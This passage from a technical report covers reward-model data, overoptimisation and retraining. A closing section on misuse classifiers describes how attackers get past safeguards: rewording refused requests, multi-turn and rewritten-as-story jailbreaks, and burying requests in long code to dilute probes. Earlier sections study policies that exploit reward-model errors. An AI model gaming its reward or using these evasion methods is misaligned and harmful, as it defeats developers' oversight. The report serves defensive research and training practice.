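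This is only indirect evidence about reward models, because DPO uses a pair both as a judgement of which answer is better and as text that the policy learns to write or avoid. A reward model needs only the judgement, since the policy later writes its own responses and receives scores for them. If both answers are poor but one is slightly better, a policy gains little from imitating it, but a reward model can still learn which fault is worse. A reward model also has to score the many strange or bad responses that a policy produces during training.

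In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds each, with every combination of on-policy and off-policy pairs. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of varied responses. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. The middle columns show how many percentage points one round of training added to the policy's length-adjusted win rate against reference answers.

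| Policy at the start of the round | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs | Policy's responses beat off-policy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B after an off-policy round | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
| Zephyr-7B after an on-policy round | +8.5 | +5.5 | 58% |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |

Llama-3 learned more from its own (on-policy) responses, while Phi-2 did better with other models' (off-policy) responses, although Phi-2's changes were small. Zephyr needed off-policy pairs first, then on-policy pairs.

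The last column shows the results of a test that Sun and colleagues propose for choosing between on-policy and off-policy pairs. The preference model compares the policy's responses with the off-policy responses to the same prompts. If the policy's responses win more than half the time, the developer should use on-policy pairs. For these models, the rule picked the better data at eight of the nine starting points, all except Zephyr after an on-policy round. Phi-2 and Zephyr are weak by today's standards. A current policy will usually write better responses than those in an old public dataset, so most developers are in Llama-3's position.

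Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs of responses by Llama-3, which are off-policy for Zephyr but better and less varied than UltraFeedback's. At the start, these pairs added 5.4 points, about as much as pairs of Zephyr's own responses. After an off-policy round, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback pairs and 12.5 for Zephyr's own. The Llama-3 pairs thus provided more than half of the advantage that on-policy pairs had over UltraFeedback, so much of the apparent benefit of on-policy data may come from better responses.

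The same problem affects a more recent result. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on pairs of its own responses in seven European languages. The average score rose in 10 of 14 settings, mostly by about one point or less and at most by 3.6 points. When they used responses from Aya, a 3-billion-parameter model, no gain exceeded 1.7 points and some scores fell. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the responses matters and their quality doesn't.

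The difference is smaller than these maximums suggest. When they trained on all seven languages together, the average gain was 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own responses and 0.2 with Aya's, though in Danish Aya's responses gave the larger gain. Aya is also a smaller model, so its best responses were probably worse. They sampled it at a temperature of 0.1 rather than 0.7, which makes responses more alike and leaves less contrast within a pair. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

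Razin and colleagues provide more direct evidence from reward models trained on different mixtures of on-policy and off-policy comparisons. Training on equal parts of each reduced accuracy only slightly, both on the policy's own responses and on other responses.

### Starting skill and coverage

A policy's starting skill determines how often its own responses provide a comparison between a good answer and a bad one. If a policy answers a kind of question well with probability p, a pair of its answers contains one good and one bad with probability 2p(1 − p). That is half of all pairs at p = 0.5 but only 4% at p = 0.02, where 1,000 labels would yield about 40 such comparisons. Most of the rest would compare bad answers with each other, and the reward model would have to extrapolate to score the good answers that training is supposed to produce. Answers from a stronger model supply the missing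 good examples. At p = 0.98 the figure is again 4%, but bad answers are now scarce, and the developer has to search for them or take them from weaker models.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states the first half of this as a theorem. In an idealised model, a DPO step leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response never appears in the data. In a real network, responses share parameters, so the probability will change, but no comparison directly controls whether it rises or falls.

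They also varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. On UltraFeedback prompts, the untrained policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 12.7%. When the chosen response was the best available, the win rate after training was between 33.6% and 36.5%, whatever the quality of the rejected response. When the rejected response was the worst, raising the quality of the chosen response from low to best increased the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%.

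This finding doesn't apply directly to reward models, because DPO also trains the model to imitate the chosen response. In a reward model's loss, each comparison pushes the chosen score up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected score down, and both kinds of response will appear during policy training. A developer who selects only the good responses carefully may end up with a reward model that overrates some kinds of bad ones.

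Pan and colleagues found that a small share of on-policy data was enough to help. When on-policy responses made up 10% of a dataset with good chosen responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% did no better. With poor chosen responses, the same share raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

### Contrast and label noise

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that clear contrasts help reward models. Lin, Lu and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's public comparisons and ranked the training pairs by the difference between the scores it gave the two answers. They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest differences, and used those models to train policies. They measured how often each policy's answer beat the preferred answer in the test data, with GPT-4 as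 the judge.

| Base model | All pairs | Largest differences | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 70% (using 40% of pairs) | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 90% (using 60%) | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 75% (using 50%) | 69% |

These are each method's best results from several dataset sizes, which biases the comparison with the full set in favor of both methods. The reward models had similar accuracy on test comparisons, so the benefit of filtering appeared only in the policy. By contrast, in experiments by Pan and colleagues, widening the gap within a pair without changing the chosen response raised a DPO policy's win rate by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

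Lin and colleagues' result seems to contradict uncertainty sampling, which selects for labelling the same pairs they remove. Label errors can explain the conflict. Suppose annotators favour longer answers as if length added 0.5 to the score. If the shorter of two answers is truly better by 0.1, an annotator will choose it with probability σ(0.1 − 0.5) = 0.40, so most labels will be wrong. If the shorter answer is better by 3, the probability is σ(3 − 0.5) = 0.92, so the bias has little effect. GPT-4's judgments on a sample of the pairs matched the original labels less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest score differences, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest.

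A close pair is therefore worth buying if its label is reliable, but may harm the reward model if it isn't. Removing all close pairs also has a drawback, because a policy's responses to a prompt may become more alike in quality as it improves, and the reward model then needs to make fine distinctions. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, results tended to worsen when they kept less than about half of the data.

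Random label errors do less damage to accuracy. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. Keeping 79% can still mean doing little better than guessing, which gives 50% accuracy. For example, a model that started at 70% would fall to about 55%.

Reversed labels move the scores closer together even when they leave the ranking unchanged. If a judge prefers one answer with probability 0.95, reversing 30% of labels lowers the observed rate to 0.68, and the score difference that fits that rate falls from 2.94 to 0.75. For a preference of 0.60, the rate falls to 0.54 and the difference from 0.41 to 0.16. The larger difference shrinks by about three quarters and the smaller by about three fifths, so multiplying every score by the same factor can't fully restore both. Razin and colleagues' results suggest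 that a policy will learn more slowly from compressed scores.

### An order of choices

For a company like the one building a pharmacists' assistant, these results suggest the following order.

1. Choose the prompts on which the policy will train, and make sure they cover what users will ask. The company would use its trial users' questions and add rare but dangerous topics such as overdoses. Comparisons on unrelated prompts can still teach general judgements, such as whether an answer contains an error.

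2. Start with public data that someone has checked carefully, or with a reward model already trained on it. Test several sources separately on the company's own test set before combining any, because the largest pool may not be the best. Shen and colleagues suggest measuring what a whole dataset adds over 10–25% of it, which is a cheap way to find out whether volume still helps.

3. Compare the policy's responses with the best available responses from elsewhere. If pharmacists prefer the policy's answer on 65 of 100 prompts, the true rate is probably between 55% and 74%, and the company should spend most of its labels on the policy's own responses. If they prefer it on only 30, most pairs should include an answer by a stronger model or a pharmacist. Either way, a minority of pairs from the other source protects against gaps in coverage.

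4. Sample several responses to each prompt and choose pairs that differ in quality. If a policy answers well only 2% of the time, 16 samples have a 28% chance of including a good answer, compared with 4% for two. The public reward model can give rough scores for choosing the pairs. Its mistakes will affect the choice, so the company should pick some pairs at random.

5. Give annotators reference works and time to check facts, and buy a second label for close pairs. If the two labels disagree, a third pharmacist can decide, or the company can leave the pair out.

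6. Add labels in batches, doubling the total each time, and stop when the fall in test error no longer justifies the cost. The company should hold back part of the budget, because the policy will write different responses once training begins.

7. Choose between the two or three best reward models with a short run of policy training, because test accuracy may not separate them.

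## Keeping a reward model accurate while the policy trains against it

As a policy trains, its outputs look less and less like the comparisons the reward model was trained on. A test set drawn from the starting policy also goes out of date, so it won't reveal the reward model's errors on the newer outputs.

### How overoptimisation happens

Overoptimisation begins with responses that the reward model overrates but the policy rarely writes. Each update makes these responses more likely, and they can eventually make up much of the policy's output. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies.

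If the errors are random, the policy still improves, but by less than its scores suggest. Suppose that quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed across responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that in this case

expected gain in quality = gain in score × V_q / (V_q + V_e),

where V_q is the variance of quality and V_e is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, responses that score 3 points above average are on average only 1.5 points better. Errors of this kind never make quality fall as the score rises. When quality does fall, the errors must follow some other pattern, such as growing as the policy moves away from the training data.

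The earlier example of answer length follows such a pattern. The quality of an answer was 6x − x², where x is its length in hundreds of words, and the reward model was a straight line fitted to answers of up to 400 words. Suppose the policy's answers start at 200 words and grow longer during training.

| Length in words | 200 | 300 | 400 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6.7 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 14.7 |
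| True quality | 8 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

The score is a good guide up to 300 words. After that it keeps rising while quality falls.

Researchers saw this effect before they applied the method to language models. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of short clips. In one experiment, they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, and the resulting reward model captured only part of the true goal. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The researchers concluded that developers should collect feedback throughout training.

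Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models, training small reward models on labels from a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. They measured how far each policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. With best-of-N sampling, the gain in true quality closely followed

d(α − βd),

and with reinforcement learning it followed

d(α − β ln d).

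The constant α reflects how quickly quality rises at first, and β reflects how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. A developer who trains far past the peak can therefore lose the whole gain.

### What more data from the starting policy can do

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training reward models on more comparisons led to higher true quality and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons worked no better than one, but one pass over four times as many comparisons worked much better. Gao and colleagues did not find a simple formula for the effect of data size.

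Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(ln M, K)).

The smaller of K and ln M limits the gain, so raising only the larger one doesn't help. Letting the policy move further raises K, and adding data raises ln M. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons of responses by one fixed policy.

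The logarithm appears because training resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so each further draw adds less. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Collecting ten times as many comparisons increases the useful KL divergence by at most about 2.3 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms).

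These figures describe growth and can't serve as settings for a training run, because some methods increase divergence much faster than others. Picking the best of 1,000 responses produces a divergence of about 6 nats, while reinforcement learning can exceed 200. The proof also assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their quality, so the limit does not cover a developer who uses such knowledge by collecting new comparisons from an improved policy.

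By this formula, enough data from the starting policy would support any gain, but *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a case in which even unlimited data would not. If the reward model cannot represent the judges' preferences exactly (the misspecified case discussed earlier), unlimited data from the starting policy gives the best fit to that policy's responses, which is generally not the best fit to the current policy's responses.

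In the length example, the line fitted to answers of up to 400 words has a slope of 2 however many answers the developer collects. But the best-fitting line for answers spread evenly between a and b hundred words has a slope of 6 − (a + b). If the policy's answers shifted to a range of 100 to 500 words, a refitted line would be flat, and training would stop lengthening them at an average of 300 words, the best length. A straight line can therefore guide the policy well if the developer refits it as the policy changes.

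Large reward models can represent functions much more complex than a line, but they still need examples. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain kind of response once in a million times, and training makes it common. A developer would need about five million comparisons, with two responses each, to see ten such responses from the starting policy, but very few comparisons to see ten from the trained policy.

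Higher accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't necessarily make a reward model more accurate during policy training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring do better on validation tests than those that give only a verdict, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses during policy training.

### Retraining on the policy's new responses

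The direct remedy is to label some of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them and continue training the policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested several ways of doing this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward model being trained had 70 million. When comparing ways of using the data, they restarted the policy from the same fine-tuned model in every round.

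| Comparisons used in round four | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 4,000 | Highest true quality |
| Equal mixture of all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than the newest round alone |
| Newest round only | 1,000 | Lowest of the three |

All three did much better than a single round. With only one round, the gold score turned negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats. The advantage of using all the data was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

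The winning method had four times as much data as the others, so its advantage doesn't show that an old comparison is worth as much as a new one. The mixture and the newest round used equal numbers of comparisons, so they are a fairer test of whether a comparison's age matters. The difference between them was small, and the newest-only result comes from four random seeds instead of eight.

The experiment's gold reward model stayed fixed, unlike human preferences, which can change. Every label from the first round was therefore still correct in the fourth, which probably helped to keep old data useful.

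Second, the policy began each round by writing the same kinds of response as in the first round's data. In the length example, suppose the first round of training lengthens answers to between 400 and 600 words. A line fitted only to those answers has a slope of −4. That slope is right for long answers, but a policy that restarts at 200 words would learn to write shorter answers, although longer ones would be better. A more flexible reward model trained on both sets of answers could learn that quality rises up to 300 words and then falls.

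The oldest comparisons would probably matter less to a policy that continued from where the previous round ended. Wolf and colleagues tried continuing the policy this way with the equal mixture of data, and it gave the worst results. The policy became overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. They didn't report results for this approach with the newest data alone. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies worked better, but the most overoptimised runs still did not recover.

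They also tried to carry information forward through the reward models instead of the data. Averaging the scores of all earlier reward models, or averaging their parameters, did about as well as using the newest reward model alone. When the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, averaging their scores did nearly as well as training on all the data by the fourth round.

Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every case. Wolf and colleagues describe an ideal end point where the reward model is stable, meaning that if the developer trains a policy against it and then retrains it on that policy's responses, the reward model stays the same. In the length example, the flat line is stable. Repeated retraining provably reaches such a point if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses.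 Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, so the rounds are not guaranteed to converge.

### Reweighting old comparisons

A developer who can't afford new labels can try to get more out of the old ones. An earlier section estimated importance weights with a classifier, but here the developer can calculate them from the probabilities that the old and new policies give to each response. For a comparison between responses A and B to the same prompt, the weight is

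w = [π(A) × π(B)] / [π₀(A) × π₀(B)],

where π is the probability under the current policy and π₀ is the probability under the policy that wrote the responses. The developer multiplies each comparison's loss by its weight and retrains the reward model. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses.

This works only if π₀ gives a probability above zero to everything the current policy might write, which is known as the support condition. The condition fails in the length example once answers pass 400 words, because we can't learn how good a 500-word answer is by reweighting shorter ones. Language models formally meet the condition, since they give every possible text some probability, but many developers sample with settings that exclude unlikely words, which can break it.

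Even when the condition holds, the weights can become extreme. If the current policy makes each of a response's 100 tokens (words or parts of words) 10% more probable, the ratio for that response is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. The weight for a pair of such responses is about 190 million.

The effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

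Suppose ten of 1,000 comparisons have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 995 and their squares to about 25,248, so the effective sample size is 995² / 25,248, or about 39. The ten heavily weighted comparisons carry about half of the total weight, so a single wrong label among them could noticeably change the reward model.

The effective number of comparisons falls quickly as the policy moves. If the logarithm of each response's probability ratio follows a normal distribution, a divergence of K nats divides that number by about e^(4K). At 3 nats, the divisor is about 163,000, which would leave fewer than two effective comparisons out of the 278,496 in Ackermann and colleagues' main dataset.

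Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, connect the same quantity to the error of a reward model that nobody has corrected. They prove that

error in the policy's average reward ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training distribution).

The coefficient C is the square root of the average squared weight, where each weight applies to a single response, not a pair. If the weights average one, C squared equals the number of responses divided by the effective sample size. For example, if 1,000 responses have an effective sample size of 39, C is about 5. If a reward model has a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, its estimate of the policy's average reward could then be off by as much as 0.5.

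They also show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in the policy's responses. If the first is 2 and the second is 5, the error is at most ten times the typical training error. The factors help a developer decide what to label next, since a large first factor is a reason to label responses to new prompts, and a large second factor is a reason to label new responses to the same prompts.

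The limit is a worst case, and actual errors may partly cancel out. A developer can't calculate it directly, because the training error depends on the true reward, which comparisons do not reveal. Tang and colleagues do not derive a rule for how many labels to buy.

### Testing why reweighting seemed to work

Ackermann and colleagues used importance weights to retrain reward models without new labels. After every 100,000 responses generated in training, they calculated new weights for the original comparisons, retrained the reward model and continued training the policy. They tested this on summarising Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to judge how often the policy's summary beat a reference summary. Pythia 1B, a small open model, had a win rate of 73.6% with three stages, compared with 62.9% with standard training, averaged over three seeds.

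Larger models also improved on the summaries, though these results come from one seed each. Qwen 2.5 1.5B went from 80.5% to 89.6% and Pythia 6.9B from 64.9% to 79.8%. Gains on a set of chatbot requests were only about three points. With GPT-4.1 Nano in place of the gold reward model, both for labelling the data and judging the results, the win rate on summaries still rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The weights themselves may have contributed very little. To keep them from becoming extreme, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power of 0.001. A comparison with a log-ratio of 100 has a raw weight of e¹⁰⁰, which becomes e^0.1, or about 1.1. A log-ratio of −100 gives a weight of about 0.9. If all the weights lie in this range, 1,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of at least 990, so weighting barely changes the data the reward model trains on. The main experiments also used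 a second adjustment, whose formula capped the weights at about 1.002.

If reweighting caused the improvement, its strength should probably matter, but a separate two-stage test found no clear trend. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, all higher than the 64.4% for standard training.

The method also replaces the standard penalty for moving away from the initial policy with a penalty for moving away from the policy at the start of the current stage. Ackermann and colleagues tested the changes separately on Pythia 1B with one seed.

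| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Resetting the optimiser and the value estimates | 60.0% |
| Moving the reference point of the penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. This suggests that the original reward model could still have improved the policy, but the penalty was limiting how much the policy improved. Weakening the penalty in standard training also helped, but less than the full method did.

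The remaining 4.2 points may come from the weights, from chance or from the retraining itself. A retrained reward model may make somewhat different mistakes from the first one even on the same data, which would stop the policy from exploiting the same errors throughout. Retraining with every weight set to one would separate these explanations, but neither partial version in the table included retraining.

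The evidence for unaltered weights comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden units. In that problem, standard training improved at first and then got worse, while three rounds of weighted retraining came close to the best possible result. A policy that writes 100-token responses can move much further from its data than one that outputs two numbers.

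### A reward that stayed calibrated

A calibrated reward can be read as the probability that an answer is correct, so about 80% of answers with a reward of 0.8 are correct. To check calibration, a developer can sort answers into ten bands by reward and find the gap between the average reward and the share of correct answers in each band. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the expected calibration error.

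Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured it throughout a training run. They work at FuturixAI, the company that built the reward model. It is a language model of about 27 billion parameters that reads a mathematics problem and an answer, and returns the probability p that the answer is correct. They adjusted this output with the formula

reward = σ(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b).

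They fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled answers by four other language models and then kept both values fixed. With a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, a probability of 0.60 becomes a reward of 0.47.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, then produced 25,600 answers over 100 training steps. The calibration error on those answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 in a run whose reward came from the same underlying language model without the company's additional training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout the run, and the gap showed no sign of widening as it would under overoptimisation. The policy's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as after training with an answer key.

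This result shows that a fixed reward model doesn't always become inaccurate as the policy changes. But all the training was on mathematics problems with known answers, where "correct" means the same thing for every policy. The experiment also used a single seed, and the judge was about 16 times the size of the policy. A stronger policy, or a run much longer than 100 steps, might have exposed errors in the judge that this run didn't.

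Calibration got worse in a second run, on problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting a and b on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. They hadn't yet tried this in training, but on a fixed set of programming answers, refitting with 100 labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

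A reward used for training must be well calibrated and also separate good answers from bad ones. If half of all answers are correct, a reward of 0.5 for every answer is perfectly calibrated but gives the policy nothing to learn from. In the first run, a random correct answer got a higher reward than a random incorrect one about 96% of the time.

The pharmacy company can run a similar check on preferences without an answer key. Pharmacists would choose the better answer in each of a set of pairs from the current policy, and the company would compare their choices with the reward model's predicted probabilities. If the reward model is 80% confident on average across 100 pairs, pharmacists should agree with it on roughly 72 to 88 of them. Agreement on only 60 would be strong evidence that the reward model had become overconfident.

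### Comparing the remedies by cost

| Remedy | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Expert comparisons of saved versions of the policy | Cannot improve on the best version reached |
| Tighter penalty | A few more training runs | Restrains good changes as well as bad ones |
| Reweighting | About 19% more computing time in Ackermann and colleagues' runs | Few effective comparisons once the policy has moved far |
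| Fresh labels | Labels and retraining in every round | Smaller gains after about three rounds |

Early stopping costs money because the company can't tell from the reward model's own score when to stop. It would have to save versions of the policy during training and ask pharmacists to compare the versions' answers, which would cost $10,000 for every 100 comparisons at the prices given earlier.

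A tighter penalty may do no more than early stopping. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty just made the policy stop sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, a looser penalty did better, so the company should try several strengths before assuming that a tighter penalty is safer.

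Reweighting requires the probability that the original policy gave to each response. The company could calculate this for its own policy's responses, but usually not for a public dataset with responses from many models. Moving the penalty's reference point is easier to try first, since it gave most of the gain in the one-seed test and requires neither reweighting nor a new reward model.

Other methods update the reward model during training without new human labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives it access to the policy's internal states, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) retrains it on signals derived from its own scores for the policy's responses. These methods may help the reward model adapt to changes in the policy's writing. But if it wrongly gives higher scores to responses that omit a warning about drug interactions, those scores are unlikely to correct the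 error.

Fresh labels are the only one of the four remedies that provides new information about what people think of the new responses. The company could save most of them for times when pharmacists start to disagree with the reward model more often than its probabilities predict. It should set some aside for testing and add the rest to its earlier comparisons. If quality has already fallen, it should also restart the policy from its original version.

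## Choosing examples for an oversight classifier

Unlike a reward model, whose inputs shift as the policy trains, an oversight classifier can face people who change their inputs to get past it. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can reword a refused request many times and needs only one version to get through. If the classifier misses 1% of rewordings and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 63%. The miss rate on last month's attacks is therefore a poor guide to how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

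The supply of examples is also unbalanced. Every comparison for a reward model contains a preferred and a rejected response, but the pharmacy company has to search for harmful examples (positives) or write them. It also has to decide which of its many harmless examples (negatives) are worth using. After the first thousand questions about opening hours, the classifier learns almost nothing from another one. It learns more from hard negatives, which are harmless messages that closely resemble harmful ones. For example, a carer might ask what dose of a patient's opioid would be dangerous.

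### Setting a threshold when errors have unequal costs

Suppose a classifier gives a message probability p of being harmful. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and letting it through has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the company should flag any message with a probability above about 1%.

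The formula uses the probability in deployment, so the company has to correct the classifier's raw output if harmful messages were more common in training. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, but only one message in 1,000 is harmful in deployment, its odds are 999 times too high. The 1% threshold then corresponds to a raw output of about 0.91, or 0.999 if only one message in 100,000 is harmful.

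### DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained activation probes to flag requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions, and ordinary programming requests can look similar too. The researchers kept some kinds of case out of the training data to see how the probes would handle them. The last column gives the weight of each error rate in their overall measure.

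| Kind of case | Training | Setting the threshold | Test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | 50 |
| Ordinary long requests | No | No | Yes | 50 |
| Short hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes | 5 |
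| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | No | No | Yes | 5 |

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. In a multi-turn attack, the conversation starts harmless or ambiguous and becomes harmful over several messages. The long inputs contained up to about a million tokens, mostly code placed around a short request.

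Even when a kind of case appeared in the training, threshold and test sets, the examples differed from set to set. The ordinary requests used for training came from one Google product, and those used for the threshold and the test came from another. None of the threshold requests were about programming, while all of the test requests were. The researchers also removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks from the evaluation because they had built those attacks from short requests in the training data.

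The weights apply to error rates, so they reflect both how bad each error is and how common attacks are. With a weight of 50 on false alarms and 5 on misses, one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests is worth accepting only if it reduces the miss rate by at least ten points. These weights imply that a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if one message in 1,000 is an attack, and about 10,000 times as bad if one in 100,000 is. A developer who copies the weights without knowing how common attacks are can't tell which ratio they imply.

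The low weight on hard negatives means the researchers would accept occasionally flagging a security professional. They first used a weight of 1 for misses, then raised it because the probes missed too many attacks. With the higher weight, their preferred probe missed 9% of short attacks instead of 17%, but flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests instead of 0.2%.

### What long training data and a new design each fixed

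The baseline was an attention probe, which scores every token in a text and averages the scores using weights that depend on the tokens. The probe can therefore learn to give suspicious passages more weight. The table compares two versions of this probe with a new design and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a prompted classifier.

| Error rate | Attention probe, short training inputs | Attention probe, long inputs added | New design, short training inputs | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
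|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long attacks missed | 87.88% | 1.34% | 4.76% | 6.06% |
| Short attacks missed | 9.98% | 9.40% | 9.74% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 35.91% | 29.34% | 32.05% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.40% | 3.33% | 11.28% | 8.74% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 43.39% | 35.50% | 27.61% | 20.65% |
| Ordinary long requests flagged | 0.00% | 1.17% | 1.72% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 10.07% | 7.04% | 5.37% | 14.09% |
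| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.38% | 2.53% | 2.04% |

The overall errors are as published, but they match a weight of 2 on misses, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the four figures would be about 7.3%, 3.9%, 4.2% and 3.1%. The order would be the same, and the new design would still be close to the probe trained on long inputs.

Averaging is a poor way to find a short request in a long text. Suppose the probe gives each of a request's 100 tokens 20 times the weight of any other token. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the request gets 69% of the total weight. In a text of 900,000 tokens, it gets 0.2%, so the code around it almost entirely determines the result.

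Adding long inputs to the training data solved this but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fitted in the training hardware's memory. The alternative was to change how the probe combines its token scores. One of the researchers' designs averages scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute a harmful passage. This design missed 3.03% of long attacks and had an overall error of 2.64%. The design in the table also relies on the most extreme values in the text. It came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best.

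A better design therefore made most of the relevant training data unnecessary, but the researchers still needed relevant test data. Taking the maximum score across windows gives a long text more chances to cause a false alarm. If each window has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, a text with 900,000 windows has about a 59% chance of containing one. One design that used maximums caught every long attack but flagged 82% of ordinary long requests, a fault that tests on short inputs would not have revealed. The AlphaEvolve search also used long inputs to compare candidate designs, though it didn't train the probes on them.

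The redesign worked because the researchers knew what had changed. A harmful request stays harmful when someone adds code around it, so they could build this into the probe. They had no such rule for attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Every probe in the table missed more than a quarter of those attacks and more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks. More examples might have helped with the multi-turn attacks, since the published breakdown of the 3,175 training examples lists only 41 of them.

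Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the probes on both kinds of attack without any labelled examples, but it costs far more to run. Using it only for the roughly 8% of cases where the probe's predictions were least certain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

### Constitutional Classifiers: rules turned into examples

DeepMind trained its probes on a few thousand examples, many of them chosen by security experts. Anthropic instead generated examples in bulk for the classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic built this training data in stages.

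1. They wrote a constitution that listed harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining school chemistry.
2. A language model without safety training wrote requests in each category and answers to them. Another model filtered out refusals.
3. They multiplied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
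4. They added a pool of harmless requests and answers, which they collected from contractors instead of from users.
5. They set the thresholds on public data and measured refusals on a sample of real conversations.

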